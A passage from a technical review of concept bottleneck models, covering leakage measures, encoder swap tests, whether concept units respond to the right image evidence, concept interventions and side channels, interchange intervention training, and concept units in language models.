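The energy-based model's leakage is near zero because the model normally predicts the robot's type directly from its encoding of the image. The concept predictions are a separate output, so putting task information in them wouldn't make the model more accurate. The low leakage score therefore isn't evidence that the predicted type depends on the concepts. Rounding the concepts lowered accuracy because any edit to a concept makes this model switch to predicting the type from the concepts.

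In the ordinary CBM, by contrast, the concept scores carried some surplus information, but rounding them had no effect on accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues had trained the model's two halves independently, so its label predictor had never learned to use the surplus.

The leakage scores come from single training runs, and the embedding model's score is hard to compare with the CBM's. A leakage estimate based on the embedding model's vectors has a different bias from one based on the CBM's single numbers. An estimate based on the embedding model's concept probabilities ignores the vectors that its label predictor uses.

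### Swapping encoders between models

A swap test doesn't require estimating information. A researcher trains several CBMs separately on the same concepts, then connects the concept encoder of one to the label predictor of another. If the units hold only concept values, the swap should have little effect on accuracy. If each model uses its own code for the label, the new label predictor will decode it incorrectly. For example, another model might reverse the four-output code, so that 0.1 and 0.8 meant "yes" while 0.2 and 0.9 meant "no". Each model would then get every answer right with its own label predictor but every answer wrong after the swap.

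Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this test on joint CBMs. They call the loss of accuracy the "swap drop" and the share that remains the "retention". One task used simple pictures of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five possible answers. They trained five models at each value of λ and tested all 20 swapped pairs.

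| λ | Task accuracy, own label predictor | Task accuracy, swapped | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With λ = 0.01, the swapped models did no better than guessing among the five answers, although the original models were almost perfect. But concept accuracy had also fallen close to 50%, so checking it would have revealed the problem without a swap test. The experiment doesn't show whether swapping can expose a subtler code in units that also predict their concepts accurately.

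On CUB with λ = 1, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that swapping encoders lowered average accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. The encoders still disagreed sharply in some cases. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were grey. A swap can also look harmful even when the codes are compatible, because some encoders are worse than others. One encoder reached only about 67% accuracy with every label predictor, including its own.

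A small swap drop is evidence against leakage only if models with leakage would have developed different codes. All five encoders started from the same pretrained image network, which could have led them to the same code. Informal experiments on CUB suggest that this can happen. With annotators' labels for each photograph instead of one set of labels per species, joint models reached about 70% accuracy and sequential models about 40%, so the joint models' units must have carried a lot of extra information. Yet when two joint models started from the same pretrained network, the label predictor of one could use most of the extra information in the other's units.

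Models trained with very different values of λ were less compatible. Models trained from random weights didn't share a code in the same way, though they were also much less accurate. A stricter swap test would therefore use encoders that started from different pretrained networks.

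## Whether a concept unit responds to the right evidence

A concept unit is grounded if it responds to the property it is named after, rather than to something that accompanies that property. Suppose that in a training set every black-winged bird appears over water and every other bird over land. A "black wings" unit could then output 1 for water and 0 for land. Its concept accuracy on these photographs would be 100%. It would also have no leakage, because an output that always equals the true label can't carry any information beyond that label. But the unit would be wrong about a black-winged bird standing in a field. Conversely, a unit that responds only to wings is grounded, but it leaks if its exact score also reveals how long the wings are.

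### Tracing a unit back to pixels

Margeloiu and colleagues judged CBMs by three standards. People should be able to see which concepts matter for an answer, the concepts alone should be enough to predict the answer, and replacing a predicted concept with its true value should improve the answer. The results with single knee concepts showed that joint models fell short of the second standard. The researchers tested the first by measuring how much each concept mattered to the predicted bird species and comparing this with the same measurement for a label predictor that received the true concepts. The match, measured by R² (1 would be perfect), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model.

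They then examined the encoder with saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a unit. The simplest kind uses the gradient, meaning how fast the unit's output changes as the pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image b, such as random noise, and turns it gradually into the photograph x. The score of pixel i is

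(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i along the way

and the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the unit's output for x and its output for b.

The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Models trained independently had the same problem as those trained jointly, so the task loss can't be the only cause.

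This evidence is suggestive at best. Margeloiu and colleagues doubt that existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks, and although they trained models on both knees and birds, their published maps show only a few birds. A gradient measures how a unit responds to tiny changes in pixels, which may differ from how it would respond if the leg were removed. There may also be a good reason for a unit to use the rest of the bird, such as to locate the wing.

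### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct test is to change the picture and see whether the unit's score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) defined a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. They measured how much the concept's score changed on average when they blacked out this region, and when they blacked out another concept's region instead. A grounded unit's score should change a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

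The experiments used three kinds of image. The synthetic images had a triangle or a square at each of several positions, and the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others. The concepts were ten everyday objects for the COCO photographs and the usual bird attributes for the CUB photographs.

| Images | CBM: own region hidden | CBM: other region hidden | Embedding model: own region hidden | Embedding model: other region hidden |
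|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO objects | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The CBM's 0.500 on the synthetic shapes is the expected result if hiding the shape leaves the unit with no information about it. The unit then gives every image the same score s. If half the shapes are squares and the unit was right and confident before the shape was hidden, its score changes by 1 − s for squares and by s for triangles, which averages 0.5 for any s.

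The same reasoning gives a benchmark for the birds. Roughly a fifth of the bird labels are "present", judging by Koh and colleagues' error rates and F1 scores, so the average change should be 0.2(1 − s) + 0.8s, which is at least 0.2. The CBM's score changed by only 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part of the bird had nearly the same effect. In one photograph, covering the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged. Filling the hidden region with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

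Raman and colleagues think the unit infers tail colour from the head and body. The labels encourage this sensible way of guessing, because a photograph can have a tail-colour label even when the tail is out of view. If so, the unit indicates the tail colour such a bird usually has rather than the colour of the tail in the picture.

Raman and colleagues also searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would alter its score the most. On the synthetic images, these changes moved the scores of a CBM with a seven-layer encoder by 1.000 on average, the largest change possible, while hiding another shape moved them by only 0.052. The shapes were independent in training, so one shape was no help in predicting another. The vulnerability therefore looks more like the general fragility of image networks to engineered patterns than a learned association. It matters most where somebody might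 tamper with the image. Neither weight decay (a penalty on large weights) nor training on altered images brought the average change below 0.6 without making the model less accurate.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models, partly because they did better in this search, at 0.724. But the table shows that on the synthetic images, hiding an unrelated shape changed the embedding model's scores almost as much as hiding the right one, which is a reason for caution.

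Other researchers have tried to make models link each concept to the right part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) derives each concept from the image regions most relevant to it, and *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) traces predictions to concepts in separate regions and tests them on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Using the right region prevents some errors, including the letter on the knee film, but a unit meant to detect a wing's colour could still respond to its shape.

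### Labels that follow the species

The CUB labels make it hard to learn grounded units. In the original data, one crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph for 312 attributes. The crowdworkers were inconsistent, with some calling a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. So Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If crowdworkers marked more than half the crows as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

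Voting removes many mistakes, but it also replaces some correct labels with wrong ones. Koh and colleagues mention exceptions caused by hidden body parts and differences in sex and age. If most photographs of a species show red males, its brown females are labelled red as well.

A unit that infers attributes from the species can thus score higher than one that detects them in the photograph. If 5% of photographs contradict the colour label for their species, a unit that always detects the visible colour scores 95%, while one that infers the colour from the species scores 100%. Testing on new photographs doesn't reveal the problem, because their labels are also assigned by species. The high concept accuracy of CBMs on CUB is therefore weak evidence that their units detect wings, bills and tails.

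Separating the two explanations requires images of birds whose attributes don't match their species. *SUB* (2025) is a benchmark of such images, generated by taking 33 kinds of bird, such as the mallard and the blue jay, and substituting attributes such as a blue breast or a needle-shaped bill.

The knee labels avoid most of this problem because they describe individual x-rays. But radiologists rated most of the features only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers filled in "absent" for everyone else. The label for a bone spur therefore depends partly on whether the patient has arthritis, so a unit could predict it more accurately by detecting other signs of the disease. Joint-space narrowing is an exception, since radiologists rated it for all patients.

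### Changing the background

Koh and colleagues tested how far their models relied on backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, each species had its own kind of scene, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains. The table compares the results with those of models trained and tested on the original photographs.

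| Model | Species error, original | Species error, shuffled | Concept error, original | Concept error, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

Concept supervision clearly helped the networks identify birds after the shuffle. The standard network was the most accurate on the original photographs but the least accurate on the shuffled ones, where it misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the best CBMs. But the concept units also became less accurate after the shuffle. Their error of 0.07 means they got about eight of the 112 attributes wrong per bird, compared with about four on the original photographs.

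It is unclear how much of that increase comes from reliance on the background, because the two sets of models were trained on different images and attributes may be harder to identify in pasted birds. Training on pasted birds with random backgrounds would be a useful control. Still, the units can't have relied on the background alone. A unit that used only the background would assign each bird the attributes of some other species. Since a fifth of the labels are "present", it would be wrong up to 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of the time.

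Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to the fact that species share concepts. In their training images, the kind of scene was enough to identify the species. But each concept applied to at least ten species, so a "black wings" unit that relied on scenery would have to learn ten or more kinds of scene, which is probably harder than detecting black wings. The advantage might therefore vanish if, for example, all the black-winged species shared one kind of scene.

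### Probes fitted after training

Fitting a probe to a network trained without concept supervision doesn't avoid the problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object to a standard image network, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each probe. For example, they ran the horse probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing horses. They then fitted a second probe to separate these 50 images from ordinary images without horses.

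The second probe was trained without any horses, yet it detected real ones nearly as well as the first. Across the 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary probes 81%, with chance at 50%. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which share a setting.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the first probe chose the second one's training images. A new probe trained on images that score high on a direction will tend to learn roughly the same direction, whether it represents horses or the fields around them. Some of the images the first probe misclassified may also have shown cows, which share real features with horses. The result does show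 that a probe can reach respectable accuracy on a concept without training on a single true example of it, so accuracy alone can't establish what the probe detects.

### Labels from vision-language models

Many engineers now get concept labels from vision-language models such as CLIP instead of from experts. The 2026 journal article *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares human labels with labels from CLIP, from Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around things named in a text, and from LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. In the table, precision is the share of machine labels that were right, and recall is the share of true labels that the machine found.

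| Labelling model | Rendered shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | CUB birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Models that struggle with coloured shapes do surprisingly well on the finer details of birds. The researchers suspect that computer-generated shapes are too unlike the pictures the models learned from. LLaVA may also have done well because of how its questions were worded. According to the 2025 preprint, each question began by naming the image's class, so LLaVA was told the species before being asked whether the bird had, say, a grey wing. It could have answered from general knowledge about the species. The human labels on CUB also follow the species, so such answers would match them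 even if LLaVA had ignored the picture.

CBMs trained on machine labels often still did the task well. One model trained on CLIP's scores detected a red pill shape in the rendered images with an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on human labels. But its "green object" unit also carried information about green and lime floors and walls, probably because CLIP scores the whole picture, so a green floor can raise the score for the phrase "green object". The unit may have learned to predict its labels accurately, in which case the problem is the labels.

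The labelling models were small even for their time, and the researchers left larger ones to future work. A current model would probably name the colours and shapes correctly, but it could still produce ungrounded labels if its instructions reveal the class or if it fills in hidden parts from general knowledge.

### When labels can identify a concept

In each of these cases, a rival property R, such as water, usually accompanies the labelled concept C, such as black wings. If C and R differ in a fraction δ of the training images, a unit that detects R perfectly will disagree with the labels for C only in that fraction. If δ is zero, a unit that detects R fits the labels as well as one that detects C, however many labels there are, and the unit will probably learn whichever is easier to detect.

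A small δ may not be enough either. Suppose a network can detect C with error e_C and R with error e_R. A unit that detects R will match the labels for C better than a unit that detects C whenever

e_R + δ < e_C

Tails, for example, are often small or hidden, so a network might misclassify tail colour in 8% of photographs. If it misclassifies the species in only 2%, and the species' usual tail colour is wrong for 3% of birds, inferring the colour from the species gives an error of at most 5%. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't change δ. Training needs to include more photographs in which the tail doesn't match the species, or clearer views of tails.

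Raman and colleagues found evidence for this when they varied how many combinations of concepts appeared in a CBM's training data. With more combinations, a unit's scores varied less between images that had the same true value for its concept. They also proved that, roughly, if several other concepts reliably predict a concept, a unit can achieve low error on it using only those others.

Held-out images usually come from the same source as the training images, so δ is about the same in both, and testing on them won't reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to models that learned spurious correlations. Researchers can break a correlation by pasting birds onto random backgrounds or covering the letter on an x-ray, but only if they know about the correlation. Honesty labels are ambiguous in the same way if every lie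 in the training data follows an instruction to lie, because a unit could match the labels by detecting the instruction.

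## Whether the output depends on the concept units

A network's output depends on a concept unit if changing the unit's value, while holding everything else fixed, changes the output. Koh and colleagues stress that this dependence is a fact about the model, not the world. Causing swelling in a healthy knee wouldn't give the patient arthritis, but raising a "swelling" unit could raise the predicted arthritis grade because swelling and arthritis occur together in the data.

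In a strict CBM, the output must depend on the concept units as a group, but the label predictor might rely mostly on leaked information and hardly at all on whether the units mark a concept as present or absent. Researchers therefore usually replace predicted concept values with true ones and check whether the task prediction improves.

### Correcting concepts in knees and birds

Koh and colleagues corrected the knee concepts one at a time, in an order they had chosen on separate data. Correcting two concepts cut the RMSE for the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model trained with a weak concept loss (λ = 0.01 instead of 1), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ratings slightly increased the error. This model's output still depended on the ten units, but its label predictor had learned to use unit values that encoded information differently from the true ratings.

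Accurate concept units don't guarantee that corrections will work well. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, although concept and task accuracy were about the same before any corrections. Independent models had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, because only their label predictors had trained on true ratings.

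On the bird task, the sequential and joint label predictors took logits as input, so there was no true value to substitute. Koh and colleagues instead set each logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the body part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially after several groups of corrections, and again most in the independent models. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections than one that passed on logits, but misidentified more birds without them (22.4% compared with 19.9%).

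The bird results probably overstate how much a birdwatcher's corrections would help. The "true" values are the usual attributes of the species, so each correction gives the model information about the correct species, even if the bird in the photograph looks different.

Later studies used the same test to look for leakage. Moreau and colleagues found that a rival CBM for pictures and text became less accurate when they inserted true concept values, which they took as a sign that its units carried other information about the task. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of CBM with a penalty on the information the concept layer keeps about the input. They report that interventions became more reliable.

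### How far a model relies on its side channel

Adding a side channel removes the guarantee that the output depends on the concept units even as a group, because the label predictor could compute the label from the side channel alone.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a direct measure of this reliance. They run the model on each image twice, once normally and once in "bottleneck mode", where the side channel's contents no longer depend on the image. One way to do this is to average over the contents that the side channel has for the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that get the same answer both times. If 60 out of 100 photographs keep their label, the score is 0.6. With 1,000 test images, the statistical bound that Debot and Marra use puts the true score within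 about 4 percentage points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. (Their own worked example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.)

Researchers tested several designs, including concept embedding models, on two tasks. In one, the models predicted an attribute of celebrity faces from other attributes, which weren't enough to determine it. In the other, they added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels in both tasks, so an incomplete concept set can't be the only cause of this reliance. Ordinary training also doesn't favor the concept units when the side channel works equally well.

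Debot and Marra then added a penalty on the difference between the two modes. Models with flexible label predictors learned to add digits without their side channels. For models with linear label predictors, relying less on the side channel meant lower accuracy, because a linear predictor can't work out the sum from the concepts alone and needs the side channel to supply combinations of them. On the faces, the penalty lowered one linear model's accuracy at judging whether a person was young only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the model's largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel units to concepts such as grey hair.

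The score detects when the output depends on information outside the concept units, which testing corrections can miss. In the invented knee network from the start of this report, the grade was twice the narrowing unit plus the side channel. Correcting the narrowing unit would always improve the grade, but all of the network's information about hardened bone would still come through the side channel.

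A high score can be misleading. If a model answers "no" for 90% of images in each mode, the two modes will agree 82% of the time even if their answers are unrelated. The score also doesn't measure leakage, so a CBM without a side channel scores 1 however much its concept units leak.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a useful model usually needs this extra information, which the true concept values don't contain. He reasons that concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model restricted to the labelled concepts will make avoidable mistakes, and he cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. He also argues that the extra information does no harm as long as the information about each labelled concept stays in the part of the network that an intervention changes.

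He states two conditions for such "benign leakage". Let C̄ᵢ be the part of the bottleneck that an intervention on concept i overwrites, and let R be the extra information that interventions do not change, such as a side channel. As before, X is the input, Y is the task label and C is the set of true concept values.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | the rest of the bottleneck) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other concepts)

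Suppose a knee's grade is 2 points for a bone spur plus 1 point for hardened bone. Each occurs in half of all knees, independently of the other, and only spurs are labelled. If R records only hardened bone, it supplies the 1 bit about the grade that the spur label leaves out, so sufficiency holds. The spur unit adds 1 bit to what R gives, just as the true spur label would, so localisation holds too. If R also recorded spurs, sufficiency would still hold, but the spur unit would add nothing and localisation would fail. The label predictor could then predict the grade without using the spur unit, in which case correcting the unit would have no effect.

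Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the conditions concern only what information is available, so a label predictor could ignore the spur unit even when both hold. He therefore treats them as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and correctable.

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a third loss to training:

task loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × task loss with every concept unit set to its true value

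When the concept units hold true values, the label predictor sees C and R. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix the first term on the right, so the encoder can reduce this loss only by making R more informative about what the concepts leave out. This gives sufficiency, provided the label predictor is flexible enough to use that information.

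There is no similar proof that the loss causes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, since the encoder doesn't have to record the true spur value again if the spur unit already contains it. This is plausible for the new loss alone. But training also uses the ordinary task loss, where the spur unit is sometimes wrong, so a second estimate in the side channel could be useful.

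### Results with 22 bird concepts

The main evidence is a comparison on CUB. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concept units identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independent CBM identified 47.6%. Their concept units were about equally accurate, with average AUROCs of 93.7% for the hybrid and 93.9% for the independent model. The hybrid's accuracy also rose as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts, and it was higher than the independent model's when all 22 concepts were correct in both. Without the new loss, correcting concepts in the same kind of hybrid had almost no effect.

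He then compared how the models used the concepts. Both label predictors were linear, so he listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid's list shared 4.31 units with the independent model's. The lists of two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01.

Any of the hybrid's 522 units could have ranked in its top five, so this is good evidence that it uses the named concepts much as the independent model does. It is weaker evidence that the hybrid uses little else, because the side channel could determine most answers without any of its units reaching the top five. For example, five concept units at 1 with weights of 2 would add 10 to a species' score, while 500 other units at 1 with weights of 0.1 would add 50.

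The bird results also support the premise about incomplete concepts less than they seem to. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a linear classifier fitted to the true values of 22 CUB concepts chosen by the same procedure identified 84.9% of the birds. Missing concepts therefore account for only about 15 points of error. Most of the independent model's errors came from mispredicting the concepts it had, and the hybrid's side channel may largely have compensated for those mistakes.

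The test on animal photographs, which used 9 of 85 concepts, is a clearer case. A linear classifier given the true concept values reached 76.2% accuracy, while Marcou and colleagues' models with side channels reached about 92%.

Espinosa Zarlenga found the same general pattern on four other datasets, but the results depended on where the extra information was stored. An ordinary joint CBM has no side channel, so any leaked information is in the concept units, where a correction overwrites it. On the animals with nine concepts, joint CBMs trained with the new loss were more accurate than independent ones before corrections, but lost accuracy as corrections began.

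### Concepts without a concept loss

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga removed the concept loss, so no part of the training compared the network's units with the concept labels. He picked 22 units in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network and trained the network on the task loss and the new loss. The units still came to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%, and correcting them also improved the network's answers.

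The labels probably influenced the units through the new loss. To compute that loss, training writes the true concept values into the 22 units, so the final layer learns to use those units as concepts. The final layer uses them the same way on ordinary passes, so the encoder can lower the task loss by filling them with values that resemble the labels. The experiment therefore shows that labels can shape a unit by determining how the output responds to it, not that concepts appear without supervision. The resulting units were much less accurate than those trained with a concept loss.

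### What a user can't see

The case against the hybrid is that someone who sees only its 22 concept scores can't tell what the other 500 units contributed. Two photographs could have identical concept scores, and so the same displayed explanation, but get different species names. If the other units were responding to the background, the concept scores wouldn't show it. Debot and Marra treat a prediction as interpretable in this sense only if the model derives it entirely from units that people can understand.

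Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful and that he sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave a certain answer. Incomplete concepts can't do the first. But they can fully explain the answer of a strict CBM with hard scores, because anyone could recompute it from the scores, even when it is wrong. That isn't possible with the hybrid. The hybrid may still be better for a birdwatcher who wants the right name and a way to correct mistakes, but it isn't better for an auditor checking for hidden influences.

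### Corrections that make the answer worse

The main technical reply to Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. It proves that correcting a concept can do unlimited damage even when localisation is exact and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

The proof uses one labelled concept C and one unlabelled property U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a numerical version, the correct answer is C + 10U. The side channel stores 1 if U differs from the concept unit's value and 0 if they match, and the label predictor recovers U by comparing the side channel with the concept unit.

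| | Concept unit | Side channel | Recovered U | Prediction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| After correction | 1 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The correction fixes the concept but leaves the side channel unchanged, so the label predictor now decodes U incorrectly and the error rises from 1 to 10. Making concept errors rarer brings the model closer to sufficiency, but replacing the 10 with a larger number keeps the average harm as large as before.

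The example is contrived, and Espinosa Zarlenga's loss would penalise it, because that loss measures the error after this kind of correction. The result is stronger evidence against using the two conditions to define harmless leakage than against the loss. But the loss covers only the case where every concept is correct, and a user may check only three of fifty.

Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on CUB. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted a correction as harmful if it left the average task loss on the test photographs higher than with no corrections.

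| Training | Change in loss, all 50 corrected | Largest rise along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the full-intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With an added monotonic loss | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Models without either loss were worse off by 0.0198 even with all 50 concepts correct. The monotonic loss in the second row penalises any rise in the task loss when one more concept is corrected on top of a random set of corrected concepts. It can change the side channel and the label predictor, but not the concept predictions. Accuracy before corrections was about 78% with or without the added losses.

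The typical harm behind the 91.2% figure was very small. If the task loss is cross-entropy, a rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value. These are averages, so the harm may be larger for some photographs. Verghese and colleagues also found more harm when the concept set left more of the task unexplained, which is the situation side channels are meant for.

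Marcou and colleagues address the side channel's failure to adjust. Their model treats the concept logits and the side-channel values as jointly normally distributed, with covariances that it predicts for each image. When a user corrects a concept, the side channel moves too. For one concept and one side-channel unit, the rule is

new side value = old side value + (covariance / concept variance) × (corrected logit − predicted logit)

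If the variance is 2, the covariance is 1, and a correction moves the logit from −1 to 3, the side-channel value rises by 2.

With 20 side-channel units, this model responded to corrections even without Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, but with 500 units and without the loss, its accuracy on the bird dataset with 22 concepts barely changed as Marcou and colleagues corrected more concepts. When they added the loss, accuracy rose with corrections again and passed 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. Updating the side channel was therefore not enough by itself. The experiments also don't isolate how much updating helped, because they don't include the same model with a fixed side channel.

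### Training the effect of a unit

A concept loss trains the value a unit takes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which instead trains the unit's effect on the output. It requires a causal model, which is a small program that computes the task label through named intermediate variables, and an alignment that assigns each variable to certain units.

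Each training step runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the aligned units' activations from the source run into the base run. It also makes the same swap in the causal model, whose output becomes the network's target. For knee x-rays, the target would be the grade the base x-ray should get if its joint space were as narrow as in the source x-ray.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that outputs "true" when two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units, one for each input:

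- first unit = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- second unit = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input
- output = "true" if the units add up to more than 1

The network is right on all four possible inputs, and a cut-off of 0.25 on each unit recovers its input perfectly. Copying the second unit from the source (0, 1) into the base (1, 0) gives units of 0.45 and 0.5. These add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false", but the causal model, with both variables now 1, outputs "true". The network and the causal model disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training step on a swap like this raised the accuracy to 100%.

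The first large test used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit points to one of the other three, which the network has to name. Training left out certain digits in each position, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, and the test measured whether the networks could still do the task when those digits appeared there. Geiger and colleagues assigned one quarter of an early layer to each digit. The second row below shows ordinary concept supervision, which uses a loss for predicting each digit from its quarter.

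| Training | Task accuracy, test | Interchange accuracy, training data | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels only | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| With digit labels | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| With swaps within a position | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| With swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| With swapped pieces of image | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

Labelling the digits had almost no effect on how the network used them. Training on swaps had more effect, raising interchange accuracy on the training data from 89% to 99%. But performance on the test improved greatly only when the swaps were between positions. These swaps could copy the activations for a 2 from another corner to the top right, a case missing from the training data. Swapping pieces of the images themselves supplied similar cases and worked nearly as well.

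Behaviour and internal structure differed more clearly in an experiment on language. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The causal model had one intermediate variable, the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. Extra training sentences made BERT's answers almost perfect but left its interchange accuracy very low. Training on swaps brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later. In a third task, following commands on a grid, swaps and concept labels generally worked better together than separately.

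If the interchange loss reaches zero, the output responds to the aligned units exactly as the causal model specifies for every swap in the loss. This shows that the output depends on those units, but they may also carry extra information that the output ignores. They may also respond to the wrong evidence, because the causal model gets its concept values from labels. If every x-ray with a spur also has a letter on the film, a network whose unit detects the letter instead of the spur will still match the causal model on every swap.

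Espinosa Zarlenga's loss is similar to interchange training but weaker. It sets each concept to its true value for the image, so the correct answer is the image's own label. Interchange training also sets concepts to values that are false for the image, so someone has to specify what the answer would then be. That is easy for digits in a grid but hard for birds, since no rule determines what species a crow with red wings would be.

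Researchers have since applied the method where such rules are available and looked for ways to do without them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to build a causal graph into a network that predicts blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and notes that results can depend on how the graph's variables are assigned to units. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) does not require a causal model. Its networks learn to predict what happens when parts of them change, without labels for what those parts do. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports interchange training on a chosen layer of the language model GPT-2.

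## Concept supervision in language models

A bird classifier predicts one label, which a list of attributes mostly determines. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in any kind of text. It has no fixed task label, and the relevant concepts number in the thousands, with no complete list of them. Even knowing every topic in a paragraph wouldn't be enough to predict whether the next word is "the" or "a".

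Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, measured how much worse language models predict text when they rely on a concept list alone. They trained small models on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next token. A strict bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, and adding a side channel closed most of the gap. A fluent language model with concept units therefore needs a side channel, but this leaves open how much of each prediction goes through it.

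### Keeping concepts out of the side channel

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of concept units and a parallel layer of unsupervised units to Llama 3, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Both layers receive the model's last hidden vector, and a final linear layer uses both to score every token. To stop the model from bypassing the concept units, they used adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unsupervised units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uniform, which, if this succeeds, leaves the classifier only able to guess.

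The concepts were the class labels of four text collections, such as "positive" and "negative" for reviews. To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text, and had a separate classifier check whether the text matched the chosen concept.

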